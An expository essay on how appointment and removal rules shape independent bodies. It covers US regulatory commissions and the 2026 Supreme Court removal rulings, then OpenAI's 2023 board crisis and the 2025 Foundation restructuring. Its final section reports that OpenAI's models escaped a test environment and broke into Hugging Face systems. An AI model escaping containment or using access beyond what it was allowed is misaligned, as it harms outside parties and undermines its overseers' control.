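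Votes are better evidence than a list of former jobs, but the study covers one agency over a few years, with only seven seats at a time, so one or two unusual commissioners could have affected the result. It also doesn't show why the former broadcasters voted as they did. Working in the industry may have shaped their views, or presidents who favored broadcasters may have chosen people who already agreed with them. A ban on appointing former employees would help in the first case, but in the second the president could still appoint someone sympathetic from outside the industry, such as a law professor.

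### Fourteen-year terms at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, has the longest terms of any of these bodies. Some of the lawmakers who created it in 1913 feared that presidents would cut interest rates to win elections. They gave its governors ten-year terms, which Congress lengthened to fourteen in 1935. The board has seven governors, and one term ends every other January.

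That timetable should give a president two appointments in four years, the first about a year after the inauguration and the second two years later. A president who started with no allies on the board would need seven years to appoint four governors, a majority. Recent presidents have appointed four in about half that time.

| President | New governors in first four years | Time until appointees held four of the seven seats |
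|---|---|---|
| Expected from the terms alone | 2 | 7 years |
| Barack Obama | 5 | 3 years 4 months |
| Donald Trump, first term | 4 | 3 years 11 months |
| Joe Biden | 4 | 2 years 8 months |

Most of the gap comes from governors who left early. Janet Yellen left in February 2018, when her term as chair ended, although she had almost six years left as a governor. Randal Quarles left in December 2021 with ten years remaining. Some seats also stayed empty from one president to the next because the Senate had not confirmed anybody. Trump inherited two vacancies in 2017, and three more governors left in about his first thirteen months. He filled four of those five seats. Yellen's stayed empty for more than four years, until Biden gave it to Lisa Cook.

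The fourteen-year term is therefore a maximum that few governors reach, and turnover in practice depends on other jobs, family and money. The long term has sometimes protected the board well. According to Devins and Lewis, John F. Kennedy and Nixon never gained a party majority on the board in the presidential terms they studied. But a governor who wants to protect the board from the next president has to stay, which may mean giving up a better-paid job for a decade.

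The seven governors set interest rates jointly with five presidents of regional Federal Reserve banks, so a U.S. president's four appointees would be a majority of the board but have only four of the twelve votes on rates.

### The dismissals of 2025

Since returning to office in January 2025, Trump has dismissed dozens of officials protected by for-cause rules before their terms ended, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). His administration argued that those rules were unconstitutional. Members of at least eight agencies sued.

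When Trump took office, Democrats held three seats at the FTC and Republicans held two. He replaced Lina Khan as chair, and she soon resigned from the commission, as departing chairs usually do. That left two members from each party, with Trump's nominee for the empty seat awaiting a Senate vote. In March he dismissed both Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

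Trump hardly needed to dismiss Slaughter and Bedoya to gain a majority. Once the Senate confirmed his nominee, Republicans would have held three of the five seats, much sooner than the average wait of 13 to 14 months for a majority. The dismissals removed the opposition from the commission. The two commissioners would have lost most contested votes, but they could have read the files, questioned the staff and published dissents. By June 2026 only two of the five seats were filled.

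Dismissals had a different effect at the labour board, where they left too few members to decide cases. The board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum, and it had only three when Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox in January 2025. Lower courts reinstated her for short periods, but the Supreme Court allowed the removal to stand while her case continued, and the board lacked a quorum for most of the year. Employers and unions could still bring disputes to its regional offices, but if one side appealed to the board, the case stopped there.

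Trump dismissed three of the five commissioners at the Consumer Product Safety Commission in May 2025. One of the remaining two left that August, so a single commissioner then ran a body that Congress had designed for five.

A president who prefers less regulation may not need a new majority, because dismissing members and nominating no replacements can be enough to stop a board from acting. The Senate can also stop a board from acting by refusing to confirm replacements, as Virginia's Senate did at George Mason University. By the end of 2007, a dispute over one Republican nominee had left the Federal Election Commission with no member confirmed for a current term. Three of its six members held temporary appointments that were about to expire, and the commission lacked a quorum for about the first half of 2008. Earlier in 2007, the Consumer Product Safety Commission could not issue new rules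 because one of its three seats was empty.

### What the Supreme Court decided

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled on Slaughter's dismissal and on an attempt to dismiss Cook from the Federal Reserve. Slaughter lost by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, and that anyone who exercises it must be removable at will. The FTC issues binding rules, judges cases against companies and sues on behalf of the government. The majority considered all of these executive powers, so it found the for-cause rule of 1914 unconstitutional. It thought later rulings had left almost nothing of *Humphrey's Executor*, and it overruled what remained.

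The ruling applies directly only to the FTC, but dozens of other commissions have similar powers and protections against dismissal. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the president can now probably dismiss their members at will. Sherman (2026), in *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now*, reports that the ruling's logic extends to the labour board, the Consumer Product Safety Commission and the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears civil servants' complaints. The justices did not decide whether it also extends to judges of specialised bodies such as the Tax Court, or to lower-ranking officials whom agency heads appoint.

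The justices in *Slaughter* did not rule on party caps or staggered terms. A president still cannot give Republicans four seats on the FTC, but can dismiss every Democrat and leave their seats empty. *Humphrey's Executor* had prevented this, and Sotomayor pointed to the FTC as proof of how easily a president could now do it. Party caps may also face a challenge. *Partisan Balance Requirements in the Age of New Formalism* had argued that Congress could not both force a president to appoint political opponents and forbid their dismissal. *Slaughter* allowed presidents to dismiss members of commissions like the FTC, which may make the caps easier to defend.

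The Federal Reserve is the main exception. In August 2025 Trump announced that he was dismissing Governor Lisa Cook for cause, alleging that she had made false statements about a mortgage before she joined the board, which she denied. Her term runs until 2038, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026). Trump had appointed two of the seven governors in his first term, and a third appointee joined in September after another governor resigned. Filling Cook's seat would have given him a fourth, and with it a majority of the board.

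In *Trump v. Cook*, the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Cook could remain a Federal Reserve governor while her lawsuit continued, because the president had not given her proper notice or a chance to answer the accusation. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reports that the court also held the governors' for-cause protection to be constitutional. The majority placed the Federal Reserve in a tradition going back to the national banks of the early republic, which presidents had never fully controlled.

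Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Allows Federal Reserve Governor To Remain In Office* (2026) quotes Roberts as writing that the government's arguments would have turned the governors' protection into "at-will employment". But the majority declined to define what counts as cause. A president could therefore give a governor notice, hold a hearing and try again, a possibility that Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* also raises. Federal Reserve governors still have more protection than members of Virginia's university boards, because the courts, and not only the president, judge whether there is cause. Nobody yet knows how serious an accusation the courts will require.

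### Should a president be able to dismiss regulators?

Roberts defended the power to dismiss on grounds of accountability. Voters elect one president, and if that president controls the executive branch, they know whom to blame when a regulator does badly and can vote accordingly. If the president must keep commissioners chosen by a defeated predecessor, no one voters can remove is clearly responsible. Roberts also doubted that protecting commissioners from dismissal freed them from politics. He thought it made them more dependent on Congress, and he cited a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who is now on the court and joined the dissent.

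Sotomayor replied that presidents already had plenty of influence, since they chose the chairs, shaped the budgets and could dismiss anyone who neglected the job. The FTC's priorities had changed under Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden, even though its members were protected from dismissal without cause. She thought that removing this protection would help a president use regulators to reward allies and punish enemies, and would weaken the caps and fixed terms that depended on it. She added that Congress had spent ninety years giving these bodies power on the understanding that no president would fully control them. Gorsuch supported the ruling but shared part of that last concern, pointing out that presidents would now control the commissions' powers to make rules and judge cases as well as to enforce the law.

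The timings from 1921 to the 2000s give Sotomayor some support. A new party in the White House usually had a majority on a commission a little over a year later, so elections did change who regulated the country. But the delay did reduce accountability, since it averaged twenty months under Clinton and the younger Bush, over 40% of a presidential term. The changes in the FTC's priorities also help Roberts a little. If commissions already followed the president once a majority had arrived, for-cause protection did less for independence than its defenders claimed. It clearly did delay the new majority and keep a few opponents on the commission afterwards. This evidence doesn't settle the constitutional question, which the majority decided mainly from the text and early history of the Constitution.

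Devins (2026) argues in *The Executive's Takeover of Independent Agencies* that political bargaining matters more than an agency's design or the court's doctrine on removal, and that Congress had largely accepted presidential control before the ruling. If he is right, the Senate could still protect a commission it cared about by refusing to confirm the president's nominees, but the old protections would have weakened anyway without the Senate's support. The years after 2025 are a poor test of his claim because the president's party held the Senate during most of the dismissals.

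Congress could still enact other protections. The Congressional Research Service suggests setting a quorum requirement for commissions that have none, or requiring more than a simple majority to act. A quorum rule would let the Senate halt a commission by withholding confirmations, but it would also let a president halt one by dismissing members, as happened at the labour board.

The effect of a supermajority rule would depend on how Congress worded it. If the FTC needed the votes of four-fifths of its sitting members, three Republicans could not act without the support of at least one of two Democrats, but a president who dismissed both Democrats would leave the Republicans able to approve anything they agreed on. If the rule required four votes regardless of how many seats were filled, the same dismissals would leave the commission unable to act. The president could still shut it down,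 but could not use it without at least one member from outside the president's party. Either version would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

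## The first oversight boards at AI labs, 2014 to 2023

A president who disliked a regulatory commission could leave its seats empty, but only Congress could abolish it. Google could abolish its first AI oversight bodies whenever it wanted. OpenAI's board was much stronger because it chose its own members and controlled the whole organisation. In November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, but within five days he had his job back and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board.

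### Google and DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million, and promised to set up an ethics board for the technology. For years neither company would say who sat on the board, so outsiders couldn't know who appointed the members, how long they served or whether any had been replaced. Google could have gradually filled the board with its own executives without outsiders knowing.

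DeepMind's managers also wanted a more independent legal structure. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) relays a Wall Street Journal report that they proposed options including a partial spinout and a legal form that nonprofit groups use. Alphabet, Google's parent company, called off the talks in late April 2021. DeepMind's work would instead go before an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives. Unlike Baylor's trustees, DeepMind's managers had an owner and could not change the structure themselves.

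In 2019 Google also tried an outside body, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. It was to advise on hard cases such as facial recognition but had no power to block anything. Google picked all eight members. Walker (2019) announced them on March 26 in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. They included a behavioural economist, a philosopher, a former diplomat and Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. They were to meet four times and serve until the end of the year.

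Within a week, one person had declined the invitation and Google employees were petitioning against another, James, according to Time. The employees objected to James's views on transgender rights and immigration. On April 4, nine days after announcing the council, Google ended it by adding a note to the top of Walker's post. Employees had no formal role in choosing the members, but their protest against one appointment helped end the council.

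Slow capture was never a danger for this council, since Google had chosen everyone on it and could close it at any time.

### Nine directors become six

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab whose stated purpose was to develop AI to benefit the public. Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla, and Sam Altman, a start-up investor, co-chaired its board. Musk resigned in 2018, which OpenAI attributed to a possible conflict with Tesla's work on self-driving cars, according to Fortune (2023). In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and capped investors' returns at up to 100 times their investment. The nonprofit's board kept control of both the nonprofit and the subsidiary.

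That board elected its own directors, and the nonprofit had no shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, notes that usually only a nonprofit's directors and the state attorney general can sue over a breach of the directors' duties. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in November 2018, later testified that she had thought OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors", as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

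The largest of those investors was Microsoft, which eventually committed $13 billion. It had no seat on the board, but it had something like the consent clauses in the Missouri Baptist charters. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 court documents and found that Microsoft's first investment in 2019 gave it an effective veto over major decisions, including mergers and changes to the company's structure. Although Microsoft could not choose directors, Musk complained in 2020 that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

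At the start of 2023 the board had nine directors. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, by then its chief executive; Greg Brockman, its president; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other six were McCauley, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo of the question-and-answer site Quora, the venture capitalist Reid Hoffman, the former congressman Will Hurd, and Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink. Hoffman and Zilis left in March. Hurd left that summer while running for president.

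| Date | Directors | Votes needed for a majority | Seats held by the four who dismissed Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Summer 2023 to November 17 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| After the dismissal | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| After the settlement | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| March 2024 | 7 | 4 | 1 |

In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, which records his October 2025 testimony in a lawsuit Musk brought against OpenAI, Sutskever said he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year but had not thought it feasible. He was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and these departures, which came in quick succession and for different reasons, produced one.

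If the three who left had all sided with Altman, the vote would have gone five to four in his favor. Nobody can know how they would have voted, but Sutskever evidently doubted that the vote would succeed with them on the board. After they left, the same four votes were a majority. Slow capture normally happens as vacancies are filled, but in this case control shifted because the seats stayed empty.

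Two new directors allied with Altman could have prevented his removal by making the vote a four-to-four tie. One would not have been enough, because four is still a majority of seven. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that the six remaining directors had vetted four candidates for one of the vacant seats and could not agree on any of them. A three-to-three split would have been enough to block every candidate, and each month of deadlock kept the board small enough for four votes to win.

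Altman might also have changed the balance by replacing a critic. In October Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised its rival Anthropic. Sutskever thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and testified that he discussed Toner's possible departure with Altman and at one point supported it. Replacing Toner with an ally of Altman would have tied the board at three each. Leaving the seat empty would not have helped him much, since Sutskever, McCauley and D'Angelo would still have been a majority of the five remaining directors.

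### Five days in November

According to Robertson and Lopatto's (2026) account of Toner's testimony, Altman's dismissal began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about him. Sutskever discussed them with the three directors who did not work at OpenAI, and they asked him for evidence. Using a form of disappearing email, he sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He left Altman out because he thought Altman would "find a way to make [the discussions] disappear".

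The four directors told Altman he was fired at noon Pacific time on Friday, November 17. They said in a public statement that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company within hours. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company could not have removed a fellow director this way.

The directors had done little to prepare anyone else. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer and their choice for interim chief executive, learned the night before that Altman would be removed. She told Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before Altman found out. Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

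By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later confirmed in a deposition that hiring the whole team would have cost about $25 billion, enough to match the pay and unvested shares employees would give up. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a founder of the video site Twitch, and Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman. More than 700 employees joined the revolt, according to Gadinis (2026).

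Sutskever testified that over the weekend the directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would run OpenAI. He opposed the merger, and it went no further because of practical obstacles on Anthropic's side. He also recalled a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever thought that could be true in extreme circumstances, but not in these.

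### The terms

Altman would not come back while the directors who had dismissed him kept their seats. They wanted an investigation of the allegations against him, and a new board independent enough to supervise it. The two sides settled late on November 21. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Meyer (2023) reported the next morning, in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*, that Altman was returning as chief executive but not as a director, and faced an internal investigation. Brockman also returned to the company, but not to the board.

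The two new directors were Bret Taylor, a former technology chief at Facebook, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Text messages released in the lawsuit show that Altman discussed candidates with Nadella, Microsoft's technology chief Kevin Scott and its president Brad Smith, then proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Smith worried that Summers was "so mercurial" and would be deciding Altman's future. Altman said he would accept the arrangement "given my conversations with him", and asked whether Microsoft could accept it too.

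GeekWire later identified the people whose names the court had initially redacted. Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella testified that he had objected to Greene and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors. None of the people Microsoft suggested had a background in AI safety. When Musk's lawyer asked why, Nadella replied that he didn't think safety was the problem and OpenAI needed directors mature enough to keep it from collapsing.

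Microsoft's influence had limits. Nadella said that Altman had started the discussion and that the board was free to ignore the advice. According to The American Bazaar, Microsoft put forward 13 or 14 people, none of whom got a seat at first. But Altman had asked his largest investor to comment on the people who would supervise him, and Nadella firmly rejected at least one candidate Altman raised with him.

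### What the participants said later

OpenAI published a summary of the outside investigation in March 2024. The law firm WilmerHale found that Altman's dismissal followed a breakdown in trust between him and the old board. It concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had hurried, without notifying important parties, making a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to the Daily Journal.

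Taylor and Summers, who had their seats because of the settlement, had hired the firm, and a finding that Altman had to go would have put them in an awkward position. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence, and a simple whitewash would not have included findings that the old board acted lawfully and in good faith. Still, the investigation's strongest criticisms were of the people who had left.

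Sutskever's testimony supports those criticisms of the process. He agreed that it was rushed, which he blamed on the board's inexperience. Most of his screenshots came from Murati, and he had not checked her account with the colleagues she mentioned. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

The old directors' complaints about Altman have some support. Murati testified that he would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). McCauley described lies, resistance to oversight and repeated crises, and said the board doubted it could trust what Altman told it. She and Toner had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on social media. Altman said that the board had discussed a chat product for months and that the release was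 only a preview of existing technology. When Toner and McCauley published their accusations in The Economist in 2024, Taylor and Summers rejected them, as The Decoder reported.

McCauley also testified that the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and describing an "evil coup". The four directors believed they were doing the job the nonprofit board existed to do. These two accounts of the directors' motive can't both be right, but nobody seriously disputes that the board had the legal power to act.

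Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter think OpenAI's board should not have had that power. In a 2026 paper whose abstract appears on LexBlog, they object that OpenAI and Anthropic take money from investors who want a profit and then let "self-appointed" guardians decide how much profit to give up. They find only one precedent, the independent board of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's under its former owner Unilever, and argue that it harmed investors and achieved the opposite of its mission. As at Baylor, outsiders had no easy way to correct OpenAI's board. In November 2023 staff and Microsoft made it back down by the crude method of threatening the organisation's survival.

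### Does it matter who holds the seats?

The four directors had the votes to fire Altman and used them lawfully, but they still lost. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* concluded that the board was now entirely subordinate to Altman, and Altman to the financial interests that had restored him. According to California Insider, Altman made a milder version of the point on a podcast, saying that the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called "its own kind of governance failure".

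If financial pressure and staff opposition can defeat a board within a week, careful rules about how long members serve and who appoints them may be wasted effort. The best-developed argument for this view starts with "amoral drift", which the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described in 2017. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a listed company because it plans to raise profits by polluting more. Small shareholders may dislike pollution, but each owns too few shares to affect the result much, so they feel little responsibility and sell. The directors foresee this and adopt the dirtier, more profitable strategy themselves to keep the bidder away. Hart and Zingales suggested protecting boards from shareholders, for example by giving some shares extra votes or by copying the entrenched boards of charitable foundations.

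OpenAI had about as much of that protection as a board can get. In December 2023, two weeks after the settlement, the law professor Roberto Tallarita published *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, which was the first work to apply amoral drift to AI companies. Tallarita accepted that good corporate governance could help for a while, but argued that the law usually handles catastrophic risks through extraordinary controls, like those on nuclear proliferation, and that governments would have to take a similar role in AI safety.

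*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* built on this and argued that the protection failed because OpenAI defended itself against the wrong people. Start-ups rarely have enough cash to pay for scarce skills and computing power, so they pay partly in shares or rights to future profits. Employees and suppliers paid this way become what the chapter calls "superstakeholders", who want profits as much as any shareholder does and could also destroy the company by leaving. Altman had once said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

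During the crisis, outside investors were backing away from a planned purchase of employees' shares and considering valuing OpenAI's equity at zero. When the sale went through in February 2024, it valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. According to the chapter, the public benefit corporation would not have solved the problem either, because that form also protects directors mainly from shareholders.

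The explanation fits the events, but the chapter acknowledges that it is partly speculation. Some of the more than 700 people who joined the revolt may have been loyal to Altman, while others may have wanted to save their jobs or been angry that the board would not explain itself. Sutskever, who came to support Altman's return, testified that he had not been worried about losing his own shares. One defeat also does not prove that every such board must lose. This one gave Microsoft only a few minutes' notice and badly misjudged the staff. A board with documented reasons, a committed successor and a plan for the weekend might have lasted longer.

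The chapter's proposed remedies concern pay more than board seats. A company could tie employees' shares to safety targets, with an outside body such as Anthropic's trust measuring the results. It could also issue bonds that convert into shares if it abandons its mission, which would dilute the holdings of everyone who had pushed it to do so. The chapter acknowledges that safety is hard to measure, that shares vesting in three years do little about dangers decades away, and that few investors want such bonds.

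### Why both sides fought over the seats

Staff and investors could pressure the directors, but they couldn't reinstate Altman themselves. Altman testified that the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed a new board. The people involved also spent much of those five days bargaining over seats, which suggests that the board still mattered. Altman insisted on resignations, the departing directors held out for successors who could supervise an investigation, and Microsoft's executives considered a long list of candidates.

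An employee revolt is also much less durable than a board majority. It depends on hundreds of people being angry in the same week and another employer being ready to hire them. Altman would have needed both again to survive a second dismissal, but the board no longer wished to dismiss him. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, observes that the nonprofit board still controls OpenAI but that its new members are pressing harder for returns to investors, and sees little chance of another dramatic firing.

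*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that directors focused on AI safety were replaced mostly by senior figures from government and the technology industry. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that the new directors worried her because they lacked "the same kind of safety experience". Different backgrounds don't prove that the new board made worse decisions, and its supporters thought the old one had lacked experience of running large organisations. But they do show that the settlement changed the kind of people on the board as well as the number of seats.

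The change lasted because the board chose its own members, so the three directors agreed on in the settlement chose who joined next. In March 2024 they added four people: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation whom Nadella had suggested in the November texts; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive; Fidji Simo, the head of the delivery company Instacart; and Altman. The commentary *OpenAI The Board Expands* counted Altman as "one very solid vote for Sam Altman" and asked about the other three.

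The directors who dismissed Altman held four of the board's six seats in November 2023 and one of seven by March 2024. OpenAI had no outside appointer. One would probably have faced the same threats that week, but it could have waited for them to fade and then filled the three departing directors' seats with people who shared those directors' concerns.

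## OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's nonprofit board had seven directors in March 2024, and only they could appoint new directors. Over the next ten months they added Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency; Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University; and Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor. In 2025 Fidji Simo left the board to run part of the company, and Larry Summers resigned. Two bankers, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined in July 2026. In September Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, became the eleventh director.

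Six of the eleven directors joined after March 2024, so newcomers gained a bare majority in thirty months. The directors already on the board chose each of them, so the new majority doesn't show that control passed to a different group. Inside Philanthropy notes that only Adam D'Angelo still has a seat among the four directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023.

### The committee's first year

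OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, shortly after it began training a new model. Bret Taylor chaired the committee, and the other directors on it were D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards and advise the full board, which meant Altman was helping to judge the safeguards of a company he ran.

That September the board turned the committee into an independent oversight body that could delay model releases. Kolter became chair and Nakasone joined, while Altman and Taylor left. The directors granted the committee its powers in a written consent dated September 15, which OpenAI has not published.

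The new membership made the committee more independent of Altman. But the board had replaced two of the committee's four directors, including the chair, within four months, which also showed how easily it could remake the committee.

### What the restructuring settled

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to move its business into a public benefit corporation that its nonprofit would no longer oversee. The nonprofit would have become a separate charity working on health care, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and pressed OpenAI to change the plan.

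OpenAI also had its own reason to keep some power in the nonprofit. Elon Musk was trying to buy OpenAI, and Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board*, reported that special voting rights for the nonprofit might fend off a hostile takeover. By May 2025 OpenAI had agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. That month, OpenAI (2025) argued in a letter to California's attorney general that a large shareholding in the new company would also give the nonprofit more resources.

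OpenAI's restructuring took effect on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. Neither attorney general objected, but both set conditions, which appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

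The Foundation holds a special class of shares that gives it the sole right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. It can also remove them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The company must get the Foundation's written approval before it changes its mission, sells most of its assets or creates other shares that carry votes for directors.

Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance investors' returns against other interests. On safety and security matters, however, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, and not what a delay would cost shareholders. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity.

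The Safety and Security Committee stayed with the Foundation. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the model stays within the company's own risk thresholds. A contract between the two organisations gives it the right to approve the company's safety and security decisions. Its chair must be a Foundation director who isn't on the company's board, though the chair can attend that board's meetings and receive its papers.

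### Who can dismiss whom

The Foundation can remove OpenAI Group's directors, but the company's charter also lets shareholders remove them by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Not For Private Gain is a campaign that opposed the restructuring, and lawyers at two advocacy groups write its reports. The campaign worries that investors could use the shareholder vote to punish directors who put the mission first.

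The risk looks modest. The charter stops shareholders other than the Foundation from removing more than a third of the board, three of the current nine members, in any twelve months. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. If each share carries one vote, removing a member against the Foundation's wishes would require the support of about nine-tenths of the other shares. The Foundation would then choose the replacement, because shareholders, like Virginia's Senate, can empty seats but not fill them.

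A separate rule protects the chief executive from dismissal. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk in the lawsuit against OpenAI. Schizer found that dismissing the chief executive now takes a two-thirds vote of the company directors who are not employees, instead of a simple majority of the nonprofit's board.

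Eight of the nine company directors are not employees, so six of them would have to vote to dismiss Altman, and three could block it. The same rule would not have saved him in 2023, when the board had only three non-employee directors and all three voted to dismiss him.

A determined Foundation could also get around the rule. Suppose three of the eight outside directors defend Altman and five want to dismiss him. The five would lose the vote on the company's board. But they also sit on the Foundation's board, where Kolter and Christiano could join them to outvote Altman and his three defenders seven to four. The seven could then remove the defenders from the company's board, leaving five outside directors who all want to dismiss Altman.

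### The second director

Both attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to have at least two Foundation directors, including the safety committee's chair, who did not sit on the company's board. Kolter was the first, so OpenAI had until October 28, 2026 to find a second.

The first new directors in 2026, Vélez and Vince, didn't help. Vélez runs the digital bank Nubank, Vince runs the financial company BNY, and each joined both boards. The OpenAI Foundation said they combined innovation with disciplined governance. In *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, Dina (2026) connected their arrival with a possible stock market listing in 2027.

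Christiano was appointed about seven weeks before the deadline. He led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021, helped develop methods for training AI models from human feedback, and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join its board and the Safety and Security Committee, and would attend the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. He remained an adviser at the US government's centre for AI standards, where he would recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

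With neither Kolter nor Christiano on the company's board, OpenAI met Delaware's condition, unless one of them changed seats before the deadline. California's wording is less clear. The memorandum calls for at least one "current" Foundation director, besides the chair, to serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" means in office when OpenAI signed in October 2025, Christiano does not count, and one of the directors serving then should have left the company's board. OpenAI also said a second director would "transition" to the Foundation alone, which suggests an existing director would move.

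The looser reading is more plausible. Delaware's version has no such word, and both versions were meant to ensure that two directors had no duties to the company. Even Not For Private Gain had urged OpenAI in November 2025 to appoint a new, independent director with relevant expertise. So the condition was probably met, although a strict reader of the California text could disagree.

The strict reading would have changed more seats. Moving one of the nine directors who sit on both boards would have reduced the overlap to eight, while adding Christiano left it at nine.

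### One group of people on two boards

OpenAI says it puts nearly the same people on both boards so that the mission and the business advance together, and it argues that separate boards would fragment the company's governance. The argument has some merit. Directors who also sit on the company's board see its budgets, hiring plans and product schedules, while a Foundation board of outsiders might learn about a dangerous model only after its release. In 2022, two of the nonprofit's directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media.

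OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* presents the Foundation as still in control of the business, with the same mission as before. OpenAI also says the new structure lets it raise money and attract staff while keeping the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion when the restructuring closed, and the Foundation will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years.

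Critics doubt that the Foundation's directors can supervise a company whose board they also sit on. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the two boards as virtually identical and the directors as largely deferential to Altman. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company.

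Kolter partly answered Weissman's criticism when he testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said that the committee had twice formally asked for delays to models, that other requests for information had also caused delays, and that the company had not pushed back. Kolter was describing his own committee, and the public does not know which models it delayed or for how long. Still, a committee that existed only for show would be unlikely to delay a product.

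Not For Private Gain objects to the overlap on more technical grounds. It argues that if most Foundation directors are loyal first to the company, their power to appoint and remove company directors mainly protects those same people from large shareholders such as Microsoft. This fits February 2025 reports that the special votes began partly as a defence against Musk. Appointment power usually lets one group check another, but nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board.

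### The September 2026 assessment

Before Christiano's appointment, Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed each of the twenty commitments. It rated five as met and eight as presumably met, often because nothing public suggested otherwise. It rated three as possibly broken, one as partly met and one as uncertain. The deadline had not passed for the other two, the second director and the first annual public report on the mission.

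The most serious doubt was about the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On June 27 OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the models crashed an internal server on July 4, staff patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

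These decisions show poor judgement, but they don't establish that anyone put profit ahead of the mission. The decisions could have come from overconfidence or a failure to understand what the models were doing. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation, but it hasn't said whether the committee knew about the earlier escapes.

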